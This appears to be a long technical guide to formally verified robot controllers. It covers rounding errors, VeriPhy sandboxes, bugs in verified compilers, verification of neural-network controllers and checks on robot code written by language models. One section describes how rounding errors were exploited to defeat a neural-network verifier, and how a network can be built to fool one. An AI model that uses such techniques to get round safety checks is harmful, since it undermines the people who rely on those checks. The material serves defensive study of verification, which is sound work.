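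The second condition will fail in almost any corridor, because most people walk faster than 1 m/s. The manager can discover this before a collision by timing people with a stopwatch. The last condition is there because of accidents like ispace's. If the hospital later sends the robot to the children's ward, someone has to time the people and test the floor there before the first delivery.

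## Checking the path from the proved model to the running code

Even if the floor, brakes, sensors and people all behave as a proof assumes, a fault in the program on the robot's processor can make it unsafe. KeYmaera X proves theorems about a controller written in dL, which no processor can run. A programmer or a tool has to turn that controller into code, and a compiler then turns the code into machine instructions. A mistake at either step, or in the drivers and operating system that the instructions depend on, can change what the robot does.

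### How rounding can flip the safety test

In the proof, the test "distance greater than the safe distance" compares two real numbers of unlimited precision. Most processors instead use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so they round every result to a number they can store. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly greater than 0.3. A program that adds gaps of 0.1 m and 0.2 m and tests whether the total exceeds 0.3 m therefore wrongly returns "true". The error is much smaller than an atom, so a margin of a millimetre would make it harmless.

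Rounding becomes dangerous when the numbers are large and the format has few bits. Suppose the example robot uses a map that gives positions in metres north of the equator, and stores them as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Around 5,000,000 m, the closest positions this format can distinguish are half a metre apart.

| | True value | Stored or calculated value |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's position | 5,000,000.20 m | 5,000,000.0 m |
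| Obstacle's position | 5,000,000.55 m | 5,000,000.5 m |
| Gap | 0.35 m | 0.5 m |
| Is the gap greater than 0.41 m? | No | Yes |

At 1 m/s, the robot should brake and would stop 0.10 m short of the obstacle. Instead, it accelerates for 0.1 s and hits the obstacle at about 0.5 m/s. With 64-bit numbers, adjacent representable positions would be about a billionth of a metre apart at this location.

Whole numbers have a different problem, called overflow. If a program stores the speed in micrometres per second, 1 m/s is 1,000,000, and its square is too large for a 32-bit integer. Most processors drop the excess digits, which here leaves −727,379,968. The program then calculates a braking distance of −0.2 mm instead of 0.25 m, so the robot accelerates even though it has only 0.16 m of room.

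The result can also depend on the compiler. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, point out that C compilers may merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, which can give a slightly different result. A rounding analysis done for one compiler may therefore not hold for another.

### Intervals and a third answer

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower bound, rounded down, and an upper bound, rounded up, so the true value stays between them. On the map, the robot is then between 5,000,000.0 m and 5,000,000.5 m, and the obstacle is between 5,000,000.5 m and 5,000,001.0 m. The gap is therefore between 0 and 1 m. Since this range includes values both above and below 0.41 m, the test returns "unknown" and the program brakes.

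This prevents the crash, but it can make the robot brake when it has plenty of room, because on this map the lower bound can be almost a metre less than the true gap. Intervals make rounding safe, but a developer has to choose a number format precise enough for the robot to be useful.

### From a proof to machine code

VeriPhy, the set of tools that put a proved controller on a small laboratory robot, uses interval arithmetic as one link in a chain of proofs. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, describe the chain as follows:

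1. A person proves the dL model safe in KeYmaera X, usually by supplying the invariants.
2. KeYmaera X derives runtime monitors from the model and combines them with a fallback in a program called a sandbox. The ordinary driving software proposes a command, and the sandbox carries it out only if it passes the monitor. Otherwise, the sandbox stops the robot.
3. The monitors' real numbers become intervals of 32-bit integers, with overflow replaced by infinity. Bohrer and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL, a general-purpose theorem prover, that a test that is true for the intervals is also true for the real numbers inside them.
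4. VeriPhy generates the sandbox in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has its own correctness proof. A further proof, in the prover HOL4, establishes that this program implements the sandbox.
5. The CakeML compiler translates the program into machine code.
6. The developer connects the machine code to the robot through six functions, which do things like read the sensors and send commands to the motors.

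The driving software needs no proof and can be written in any language, because the monitor rejects its unsafe commands. An "unknown" result counts as a failure.

### The experiment

Bohrer and colleagues ran the result on a GoPiGo3, a small robot controlled by a Raspberry Pi computer. The robot has a top speed of 25 cm/s and a laser sensor that measures distance to within 3 cm. A control cycle took up to 220 ms, mostly because the sensor's driver was slow. Under the model's simple rule, the robot may drive on only if it has at least 220 ms × 25 cm/s = 5.5 cm of room. The sandbox measures time in milliseconds, speed in millimetres per second and distance in micrometres, so it can calculate this product exactly, as 55,000 micrometres.

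The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove towards it. It ran either correct driving software or a deliberately faulty version that jumped to top speed near the obstacle. When the robot was about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, the sandbox took over, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm away. It also stopped in time when the obstacle moved towards it.

This experiment shows that the sandbox is fast and precise enough for this robot, and that it can override faulty software. It is less informative about sensor error. The proof of the CakeML program treats every reading as exact, although the laser can be wrong by more than half of the 5.5 cm. A safety margin of about 3 cm made up for this, but the theorem did not include that margin.

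In simulation, Bohrer and colleagues also tried large disturbances and an obstacle that attacked the robot. The monitors detected both, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of the outcome. According to the text, the fallback kept the robot safe, while according to a caption, the environment caused a collision. VeriPhy doesn't guarantee safety in such cases because the surroundings no longer match the model.

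The pipeline also produced sandboxes for a train and for a robot that controls its own acceleration, but Bohrer and colleagues didn't run these on hardware. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* mentions follow-up work intended to support a wider range of models.

### What VeriPhy leaves unproved

A proof's trusted base is everything the proof relies on being correct but does not check. Bohrer and colleagues state theirs openly.

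| Trusted part | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Cores of Isabelle/HOL and HOL4, about 12,000 lines | They accept only valid proofs |
| Definitions copied from Isabelle/HOL to HOL4 | The copies mean the same as the originals |
| Program that reads proofs from KeYmaera X | It reads them correctly |
| Solvers for real arithmetic | Their answers are right |
| Memory isolation | The driving software can't overwrite the sandbox |
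| The six connecting functions | They report the true readings and carry out the commands |

The six functions are the most likely source of trouble, because developers write new ones for each robot. Suppose the sensor stops responding and its driver keeps returning the last reading, 75 cm. The monitor for the surroundings won't detect this, because it checks only that the distance isn't too small. The robot then drives into the wall at top speed, even though all the theorems are true.

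The program can also run out of memory, and the correctness theorem for the machine code allows it to exit if this happens. If the motors then keep carrying out the last command, the robot continues to move with no program in control. A developer should therefore add a separate circuit that cuts the power when the program stops responding.

### How far to trust the prover

KeYmaera X is a program and could contain errors. To limit this risk, its developers put all the code that can affect the validity of a proof into a small core, which had about 1,700 lines in the 2015 release. The rest of KeYmaera X searches for proofs, and the core checks every step found by the search, so an error in the search can make a proof fail but can't get a false theorem accepted.

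Researchers have also proved in Isabelle/HOL and in Coq that the core's axioms and rules never lead from true formulas to false ones. Those proofs don't cover the core's code, which might still apply the axioms and rules wrongly. For VeriPhy, Bohrer and colleagues therefore wrote a second checker for KeYmaera X proofs and proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL. Running it inside Isabelle/HOL would have taken days for proofs of about 200,000 steps, so they translated its definitions to HOL4 by hand and compiled them. The compiled checker took 6.5 s to check the robot's proof.

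These checks don't cover the real arithmetic at the end of a proof. KeYmaera X passes the arithmetic to external solvers such as Mathematica and Z3, and the theorem about the second checker assumes that their answers are right. For example, if a solver wrongly reported that s² ≥ s for every speed s ≥ 0, which is false at 0.5 m/s, KeYmaera X would accept any proof that relied on that result. Arithmetic can also be most of the work in a proof, as it was for the ground robots.

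Solvers that produce a proof of each answer would close this gap, but Bohrer and colleagues say making them fast enough is an open problem. Until then, a developer can give the same formulas to a second solver and test the formulas with random numbers. Two independent solvers are unlikely to make the same mistake, though neither check is a proof.

General-purpose provers have errors too. Monniaux and Boulmé cite a count of about one critical bug a year in Coq, and one allowed users to prove a contradiction. They think it very unlikely that someone would exploit such a bug by accident and that inspection and testing would both miss it. This seems right, so a buyer should worry less about the prover's core than about the code around the proof.

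### Where verified software has failed

There is similar evidence from other fields. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems that keep data consistent across several servers.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | The server crashes when a message arrives in pieces |
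| Specification | 2 | The specification doesn't rule out carrying out a request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | The build tool passes incorrect programs |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None found in more than eight months |

A robot's driver could easily mishandle a message that arrives in pieces. Suppose a sensor sends each distance in millimetres as two bytes, so 300 mm is sent as 1 and 44. If the driver misses one byte, it may pair the 44 with the 1 from the next message and report a wall 30 cm away as 11.3 m away.

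The error in the build tool was worse because it undermined the proofs themselves. When the prover crashed, the tool reported that the program had passed, even if the program contained a plainly false statement. The downloadable version of the system included incompatible files that made the prover crash. Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing the tools on programs that should fail. A buyer can ask the developer to do the same by setting the robot's braking power to zero in the proof file and running the proof again.

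Researchers exposed a gap in one specification by changing seven lines to disable the code that handles duplicate requests. The system still passed verification. Deleting the safety controller from a car model similarly tests whether the theorem depends on it.

The study found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, which is good evidence for verification. Users and developers reported 12 such bugs within a year in four widely used systems without proofs. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. They also studied only three research prototypes and didn't search the operating system, the hardware or the core of the prover for bugs, so the study can't show that those parts are reliable. Their tests for the unverified parts detected 13 of the 16 bugs, which suggests that testing should concentrate on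 the places where proved and unproved code meet.

### Random tests of a verified compiler

Even a correct program can become unsafe if the compiler translates it incorrectly. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested for such errors using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If one output differs from the others, the compiler that produced it is probably wrong. Over three years, they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code without warning at least once.

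Yang and colleagues found six translation bugs in CompCert, a C compiler whose developers have proved that its output matches the source program. In one case, CompCert mistranslated a test of whether −1 is at most a number that is always 0 or 1, so the compiled program returned "false" when the answer should always be "true". All six bugs were in a part of CompCert that had no proof. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of that part.

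Another problem was that the proof relied on a description of the processor that left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. The assembler, which turns CompCert's text output into machine code, rejected numbers over this limit, so no faulty program could run.

The optimizing part of the CompCert C compiler has a correctness proof. Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in that part after about six years of processor time, though they found such bugs in the same part of every other compiler they tested. This is strong evidence that the proof works, but Csmith, the tool that generated their test programs, didn't generate floating-point numbers at the time. The results are therefore little evidence about the arithmetic in most robot controllers.

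Later bugs in CompCert were also at the boundary of what its proof covers. Monniaux and Boulmé list one that made CompCert print the inputs of some fused multiply-add instructions in the wrong order, and another that could make compiled programs copy memory incorrectly on four types of processor. CompCert's users also have to trust the assembler. CakeML's compiler doesn't need one because it produces machine code directly. CompCert's theorem covers only C programs without undefined behaviour, so it guarantees nothing about a robot program that, for example, reads past the end of an array.

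### When rounding defeats a neural-network verifier

Tools that verify neural networks often use floating-point arithmetic too, so rounding can affect both the network and its verification. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can make a verified claim false. They used MIPVerify, a tool meant to prove that a network gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of a given one.

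One attack starts with an image that passed verification and darkens it until it only just passes. It then searches within the permitted distance of that image for the one closest to changing the network's answer, and adds tiny random changes to try to make rounding change the answer. The attack was tested on 64 images, with five ways of running the network on ordinary processors and graphics chips. In 82 of the 320 cases, it found an image that changed the answer, although MIPVerify had ruled this out.

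The attack's success varied greatly with the method of calculation. For one set of photographs, it worked on 25 of 32 images with a fast method that rounds more, but on only 6 with another method on the same chip. A verification result therefore applies to the combination of a network and the software and chip that run it. A developer who moves a verified network to a faster chip needs to check whether the result still holds.

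Jia and Rinard searched for images at the very edge, so their success rate isn't the probability of an error in ordinary use. For a robot in a corridor, a wrong training example or a dirty lens is a much more likely cause of failure. The attack matters more where somebody might tamper with the images or supply a network designed to make the verifier give a wrong result. Jia and Rinard also showed that such a network can be built.

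Verifying a slightly larger distance than needed gives no guarantee, because the rounding error can be much larger than that margin for some networks. One sound approach is to keep upper and lower bounds for every rounding error, though the result then holds only for a specific way of running the network. Another is to use networks restricted to a small set of numbers, so that the verifier and the robot can calculate exactly the same values.

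### Drivers, middleware and the operating system

Many robots use ROS 2, a collection of software that lets a robot's programs exchange messages. By default, it keeps the ten newest messages of a stream in a queue and delivers the oldest first. Suppose the example robot's distance sensor sends ten readings a second, and the controller takes one from the queue in each 0.1 s cycle. If the controller stalls for a second, the queue fills up. The controller then resumes its normal pace but never catches up, so every reading it uses is about a second old. At 1 m/s, a wall is 1 m closer than the controller calculates, and the robot hits it without braking.

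If sensor messages queue up, the control program still runs every 0.1 s but acts on old readings, so a developer who measures only that interval won't notice the fault. The reaction time in the proof has to include the age of the reading. Keeping only the newest message prevents the backlog, and checking each reading's time stamp also catches delays elsewhere.

The operating system has to keep programs out of each other's memory, since a faulty camera program could otherwise overwrite the sandbox. Ordinary Linux has no proof that it does this. The seL4 kernel is much smaller, and its developers have proved that it enforces this separation when correctly configured. They state several assumptions of their own:

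- The processor and memory work as specified.
- The parts of the kernel written directly in machine instructions are correct, as is the code that starts it.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- Devices that write directly to memory are switched off, trusted or restricted by hardware.

The last assumption matters for robots because cameras often write images directly to memory. A faulty driver can give the camera the wrong address, and the next image then overwrites the sandbox without involving the kernel. Some processors have a unit that restricts where each device may write, so a buyer should ask whether the robot's processor has one and whether the developer has configured it.

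Combining two verified products doesn't necessarily produce one continuous proof. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, lead designer of the verified kernel seL4, who says that compiling it with the verified compiler CompCert would leave a gap. The two proofs use different logics, and nobody can be certain that they make the same assumptions about the meaning of C. He considers it safer to use an ordinary compiler and then prove that its output matches the source code. A developer who lists a verified model, a verified compiler and a verified kernel should therefore say who checked that each proof's assumptions match what the next one establishes.

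## Checking controllers that were learned or written by a language model

People wrote nearly all the controllers described so far and kept them short enough to prove correct. Many newer robots run a neural network that learned by trial and error, or code that a language model wrote from an instruction. When a developer calls such a controller "verified", a buyer should ask what was proved safe, and in which model of the robot and its surroundings. The proof may cover a simpler program that imitates the network, or a set of limits within which the network may choose its actions.

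### Programs that imitate a network

Reinforcement learning runs a network's commands in a simulator and adjusts the network until they earn a high reward. Between 2018 and 2020, three studies extracted a short program that behaves much like the network and proved that program safe, instead of verifying the network itself.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) extracts a decision tree from a neural network. The tree chooses each command by a series of comparisons. The algorithm, VIPER, runs the network in the simulator and fits a tree to its commands, giving extra weight to situations where a wrong command would lose the most reward. It then runs the tree, records what the network would have done in the situations the tree reaches, and uses those records to fit a better tree.

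For the example robot, such a tree might look like this:

| Speed | Accelerate if the distance exceeds | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 m/s | 0.15 m | Brake |
| 0.5 to 1 m/s | 0.41 m | Brake |
| Above 1 m/s | Never accelerate | Brake |

Checking that this tree is safe around stationary obstacles takes two comparisons. The formula for static safety requires a distance of 0.145 m at 0.5 m/s and 0.408 m at 1 m/s, and less at lower speeds, so both thresholds are large enough. If training had produced a threshold of 0.12 m, the check would fail, and the developer could fix the tree by changing that one number, which would not be possible with a network.

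Bastani and colleagues tried a complete proof on a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle must keep a bouncing ball from falling off the screen. The network and a tree with 31 nodes both played perfectly in tests, but the solver Z3 found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. They found two repairs, either of which made the proof succeed within five seconds. One added a comparison to the tree, and the other made the paddle slightly longer, which changes the plant instead of the controller.

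The original network didn't lose from that position, but Bastani and colleagues couldn't tell whether it would lose from another. Finding a fault in the tree, or proving a property of it, therefore doesn't show that the network has the same fault or property.

### The equations behind the proofs

The three studies proved their programs safe in simple textbook systems.

| Study and task | Equations in the proof | Property proved |
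|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, simplified Pong | The ball moves in straight lines and bounces without losing speed | The repaired tree never loses |
| The same, pole on a cart | A linear approximation, for ten time steps | The pole stays up |
| The same, second tree for the pole | A polynomial approximation of degree 5 | The pole returns to upright from a small tilt |
| Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, pendulum | A polynomial approximation, advanced in fixed time steps | The pendulum never falls |
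| The same, Duffing oscillator | `x' = y, y' = −0.6y − x − x³ + a`, advanced in fixed time steps | x and y stay between −5 and 5 |
| Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, ten tasks | Upper and lower bounds made of straight pieces | The system stays safe for a limited time |

The proof for the pole is weak, since it covers only ten steps and a full test run lasted 200. The first tree kept the pole up in every test but wasn't stable, meaning it didn't reliably return the pole to upright. Bastani and colleagues had to train another tree, with a different teacher, to prove stability.

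Zhu and colleagues searched for programs even simpler than trees. For the pendulum, they found `a = −12.05η − 5.87ω`, where η is the angle and ω is how fast it changes, so the controller pushes against the pendulum's lean. Their tool then looks for a barrier certificate. If it can't find one that covers all starting states, it proves the formula safe for a smaller region and finds another formula for the rest. The Duffing oscillator, a standard test equation, needed two formulas.

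These proofs cover an unlimited time, but they use a model in which the robot moves in jumps. The length of each jump is calculated from the robot's speed at the start of it, an approximation known as Euler's method. If the example robot accelerates from 1 m/s for 0.1 s, Euler's method puts it at 0.100 m, while the real robot covers 0.105 m. A program proved safe in this model could therefore hit an obstacle 0.103 m away. Using shorter time steps reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

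Zhu and colleagues state that a proof about the program does not carry over to the network, so they use both. The network controls the system, and the program takes over whenever the network's next command would take the system outside the region covered by the proof. In 1,000 simulated runs of a pendulum with strict limits, the network alone failed 41 times. With the program as a backup, it never failed, although the program overrode only 414 of five million commands. The program alone settled more slowly than the protected network in all 15 tasks, and took almost three times as long for the pole on a cart.

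A robot that learns in the real world can crash while learning, so Anderson and colleagues made proof part of the training. Their method, REVEL, trains the network while a proved program protects it, extracts a better program from the improved network, proves that program too, and repeats. REVEL never has to verify a network. Existing tools had failed to verify any of their networks within half an hour. Two common training methods without this protection broke the safety rule during training in eight of the ten tasks.

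REVEL's equations also set bounds on the motion, which is a more careful method than ordinary approximation. Where the motion involves a sine, for example, the researchers drew straight lines above and below it, so the true curve lies between them. But they built these bounds by hand from the known physics of each simulated task, and REVEL doesn't correct them as it learns. Anderson and colleagues warn that users who describe the surroundings wrongly may feel safer than they are.

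All three studies ran their controllers only in simulation. Later work on extracted trees has focused on improving the trees rather than on using more realistic equations. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible balance of size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that people can't work through VIPER's deep trees by hand. VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes for the real Atari version of Pong, and Bastani and colleagues couldn't try to prove that this tree never loses because they had no equations for the game.

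### Proving that a network stays within limits

The other approach keeps the network and proves that its own commands stay within a control envelope, which is a proved dL controller that allows several commands in each state. The ground-robot model is one example. If the network only chooses commands that the envelope allows, the envelope's safety theorem also covers the network.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turned this idea into a method called VerSAILLE. It takes the envelope's invariant and a monitor formula, which KeYmaera X derives from the envelope and which is true exactly when a command is allowed. For an example robot whose network chooses between full braking and full acceleration in front of a wall, the condition to verify is:

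`distance > s²/2b → (network brakes ∨ distance > s²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εs))`

At 1 m/s, the network must therefore brake whenever the wall is between 0.25 m and 0.41 m away. Beyond 0.41 m it may brake or not. Below 0.25 m the condition requires nothing, because a robot that has obeyed it so far is never that close to the wall at 1 m/s. The condition covers a single decision and contains no differential equations, because the dL proof already covers the motion. Teuber and colleagues proved that meeting this condition is enough for safety over an unlimited time.

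Most tools for verifying networks accept only linear conditions, and the square of the speed is not linear, so Teuber and colleagues wrote NCubeV. It encloses each curve between straight lines, uses an existing tool to search for violations, and then checks every suspected violation against the exact curve. This works because NCubeV handles networks made of ReLU neurons, which output the larger of their input and zero. Within a small region of inputs, such a network is a linear formula.

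They applied the method to neural networks for ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system for airliners, using the regions from the 2015 study by Jeannin and colleagues as the envelope. For intruders in level flight, they checked eight cases, which differed in the advice the pilot had previously received. The networks were safe in the two cases where that advice was not to climb or not to descend. In each of the other six, NCubeV found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe advice. In one example, the pilot has been told to climb, the network changes the advice to descend, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later.

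The two positive results don't cover the network's "clear of conflict" output, and a partial search with climbing or descending intruders found unsafe advice in these two cases too. The networks had 270 ReLU neurons, the most that Teuber and colleagues had verified. That is enough for a controller that receives a few numbers, such as distance and speed, but far too few for a network that interprets camera images.

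### A neural car on a highway

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies this approach to a network trained in an ordinary driving simulator. In the case study, which comes from the ABZ conference, the network controls one car among others on a highway. The paper models this as two cars in a single straight lane. The other car may accelerate or brake at any moment within its limits. The network's car makes a new decision at least once every ε seconds, and its brakes may vary in strength but always provide braking of at least b.

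The envelope uses the cruise-control formula, with the chosen acceleration in place of the maximum. If the car is ahead of the other car, a mirrored condition prevents a collision from behind. KeYmaera X took about 15 seconds for each of the two main safety proofs.

The network has three outputs, and the largest determines whether the car brakes, holds its speed or accelerates. Prebet and colleagues proved that a controller of this form, with the envelope's checks included, does only what the original envelope allows. They then simplified the monitor formula for a car driving behind another and used KeYmaera X to confirm that the simpler version was equivalent under stated assumptions. It amounts to the following, where v is the speed of the car behind, u is the speed of the car in front and B is the front car's hardest braking. The last column assumes that both cars are driving at 25 m/s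 and can accelerate and brake at 5 m/s², and that the network runs once a second.

| Network's choice | Required gap between the cars | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | None beyond the invariant, `gap > v²/2b − u²/2B` | Any gap |
| Hold speed | `gap > v²/2b − u²/2B + vε` | 25 m |
| Accelerate | `gap > v²/2b − u²/2B + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + vε)` | 55 m |

NCubeV searched for states in which the invariant holds but the network makes a forbidden choice. In 3.6 hours, it found 14,917 regions of such states. The researchers started simulations from these regions. In 538 of them, the car crashed in ordinary traffic, although braking would have prevented it. When the car in front made an emergency stop, there were 3,593 crashes.

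The likely reason is that cars in the simulator rarely brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond. In a separate test, the car in front braked hard and the network's own car had weak brakes. The network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. It never crashed when a runtime monitor based on the same formula overrode its unsafe commands.

Prebet and colleagues then trained a second, smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, and made emergency stops common during training. This network completed 1,000 test runs behind a hard-braking car without a crash. By the calculation used for the 459 simulated scenarios, that would support 99% confidence that it fails in fewer than 0.5% of such runs. But NCubeV found 11,059 regions of forbidden choices, and simulations started from them produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car.

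Both results can be true, because the test runs started at random and the verifier searched specifically for failures. The study shows that a controller can complete 1,000 test runs without crashing and still have thousands of distinct ways to crash. The number of regions doesn't measure how likely a crash is, and the counts for the two networks aren't comparable, because the second analysis covered up to five cars instead of two.

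### A simulator that disagreed with its specification

Some of the crashes were errors in the simulator, which used Euler's method. In 221 simulations with the second network, the car crashed even when it made an emergency stop, which the dL theorem rules out. With ten steps a second, Euler's method makes the example robot brake from 1 m/s to a stop in 0.30 m instead of 0.25 m, so it would hit a wall 0.28 m away. With 100 steps a second, it stops after 0.255 m and doesn't reach the wall. Prebet and colleagues likewise found that the emergency-stop crashes disappeared with finer steps, while almost all the crashes caused by the network's choices remained.

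A more serious mismatch was in what "brake" meant. In the written specification, braking always slows a moving car. In the simulator's configuration for the networks supplied with the case study, braking only lowered the target speed by 5 m/s. A car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would therefore respond to "brake" by speeding up to 15 m/s. A proof based on the specification would not have applied to those networks, so the researchers changed the configuration and trained their own networks.

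Despite the study's title, neither network has a safety proof. The proved object is the envelope, and, if a monitor enforces it, the combination of network and monitor in the modelled lane. The network analysis also relies on several assumptions:

- The network receives exact positions and speeds.
- Other software converts its three outputs into the right acceleration.
- The car stays in its lane behind another car.
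- Among the cars farther ahead, each is slower than the one in front of it.

The last assumption makes chain collisions ahead less likely to matter, but dense traffic often violates it. The negative result is still informative because the developer gets a list of dangerous situations to use in training, and a buyer learns that good test scores were not enough.

### Robot code from a language model

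A language model can turn an instruction such as "take the sample to the lab" directly into a program for a robot. Researchers usually check such programs against formulas in temporal logic, which describes the order of events. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) explains how this works for a mobile robot. Each moment of the robot's path has a list of the statements that are true then, such as "the robot is in the lab", and a formula defines which sequences of these lists are acceptable.

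Recent systems differ in what they check:

- In *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (2025), a language model first writes a specification of the task and then a Python program that calls the robot's skills in order. A solver checks the program against the specification. If it finds a violation, the language model receives the result and revises the program.
- *T3 Planner* (2025) describes a motion planner that checks a language model's route and timing with signal temporal logic, which gives each plan a margin. If a robot must stay 0.5 m from every wall and its route comes within 0.7 m, the margin is 0.2 m. A negative margin sends the plan back for revision. For the generated controller code, the planner only checks the syntax and simulates a set of typical cases.
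- LIMP, which *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes, translates an instruction into temporal logic and then constructs the robot's behaviour from the formula, so there is no separate plan to check afterwards.

These checks can catch programs that skip a step or drive through a forbidden area. But a check on the order of skills assumes that "drive to the lab" works as described, so it doesn't replace a proof about braking. Simulating typical cases is testing, even when the criterion is a logical formula. If those cases contain only stationary obstacles, a generated controller that keeps 0.41 m from everything would pass, although the example robot needs 1.06 m when obstacles move at up to 1 m/s.

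A proof also covers only the program that somebody checked, so a robot that requests new code for every instruction needs a new check each time. The problem is greater when a language model keeps choosing actions while the robot is working. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of this field, points out that standard temporal logic treats a property as either satisfied or not, while the safety of a system with random behaviour is a matter of probability. Some tools therefore calculate a bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

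### A correct proof of the wrong requirement

When people write the specification and a language model writes the code, a check compares two independent descriptions of the task. When a language model writes both, it may misunderstand the instruction and repeat the mistake in both places, so the program passes the check despite the mistake. The same can happen with the other files that a proof relies on.

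| Written by the language model | Possible mistake | Why the proof still succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | It leaves out the order of two tasks | The program satisfies the formula as written |
| Model of the robot | It sets b to 4 m/s² instead of 2 m/s² | In the model, the robot stops in time |
| Sensor interface | It divides centimetres by 10 to get metres | The proof starts from the converted distance |

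With the wrong value of b, the example robot may accelerate from 1 m/s when a wall is 0.26 m away, and it then hits the wall at almost 0.8 m/s. The wrong conversion makes a wall 30 cm away appear to be 3 m away.

The mistake in the specification is harder to notice. Suppose a nurse tells a hospital robot, "Go to the kitchen, but disinfect yourself first." In temporal logic, F means "at some point" and U means "until", so a correct translation is:

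`F kitchen ∧ (¬kitchen U disinfected)`

The robot must reach the kitchen at some point and must stay out of it until it has disinfected itself. A language model might instead write:

`F kitchen ∧ F disinfected`

This formula requires both events, but not in a particular order. A program that drives to the kitchen and disinfects the robot afterwards satisfies it, and the verifier correctly reports success. Neither a better solver nor a more careful proof would help. If 5% of translations contain such mistakes and the verifier never errs, up to 5% of the "verified" programs may still do the wrong thing. A success rate is therefore informative only if people judged success by the original instruction instead of the generated formula.

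The most direct remedy is to let a person inspect the translation. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* recommends inspecting both the formula and the referent map, which records the real places that the words refer to. Even a correct formula sends the robot to the wrong place if the map links "kitchen" to the staff kitchen instead of the ward kitchen. Few nurses can read temporal logic, so a developer could instead show them two short routes, one that the formula allows and one that it forbids. If the allowed route went to the kitchen before disinfecting, a nurse would spot the mistake immediately.

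*NeuroSTAR* (2026) cites several tools that other researchers have developed for the translation itself. nl2spec translates interactively, so the user can correct the result along the way. ConformalNL2LTL uses conformal prediction to give a statistical guarantee that the translation is correct, if new instructions resemble the ones used for calibration. LTLCodeGen ensures that formulas are syntactically correct, but it wouldn't catch the mistake about the kitchen, because both formulas are syntactically correct.

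For collisions, a developer can avoid much of this problem by having people, rather than the language model, write the safety requirement. They can write the control envelope once, measure b and ε on the real robot, and prove the envelope in KeYmaera X. Each generated program then has to stay within that envelope, just as a neural network does. The proof covers only collisions, so a misunderstood instruction could still send the robot into the kitchen before it has disinfected itself.

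## Checking the assumptions while the robot runs

A hospital can measure how fast people walk in a corridor before the first delivery, but someone may mop the floor an hour later. The robot therefore has to keep checking some of the proof's assumptions while it drives.

### An untrusted controller under supervision

VeriPhy's sandbox and the safeguard on the neural highway car both use an arrangement called Simplex, in which a trusted monitor checks an untrusted controller's commands and a trusted fallback replaces any that fail. Once the robot is safe again, the untrusted controller regains control. Bohrer and colleagues trace Simplex to a method that Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan published in 1998 for upgrading control software on running systems.

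Only the monitor and the fallback have to be correct, and both are far simpler than the driving software. A developer can retrain a network without a new proof as long as the monitor's model still fits the robot.

The condition is hard to choose. It must account for the robot's whole stop, so checking only the safety requirement, for example that the robot stays at least 0.3 m from everything, isn't enough. In ordinary software such a check may be enough, because a program can stop as soon as it breaks a rule. A physical system can't go back in time and try something else, as Mitsch and Platzer pointed out in 2018. The example robot needs 1 m to brake from 2 m/s. If its monitor triggers braking only when a wall is 0.3 m away, the robot hits the wall at almost 1.7 m/s. A safety proof already contains the stopping calculation that the condition needs.

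### Deriving the monitor from the proof

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, describe a method that derives the condition from a model with a safety proof. The monitor has to answer one question: could the proved model have produced the new values from the previous ones? In dL this is a formula with `⟨ ⟩`, which is true if at least one run produces them. For the robot on a straight track, with a⁺ as the acceleration that the driving software has chosen, the formula is

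`⟨a := −b ∪ (?safe; a := A)⟩ (a = a⁺)`

A robot can't evaluate this quickly enough, because the program contains open choices and a full model also contains differential equations. KeYmaera X therefore removes the program one construct at a time, using the axioms of dL:

1. A choice can produce the new value if either option can, so `∪` becomes "or".
2. A test adds its condition, so `?safe` becomes "safe and".
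3. An assignment replaces the variable with its value, so `a := −b` leaves `−b = a⁺`.

The result is plain arithmetic:

`a⁺ = −b ∨ (safe ∧ a⁺ = A)`

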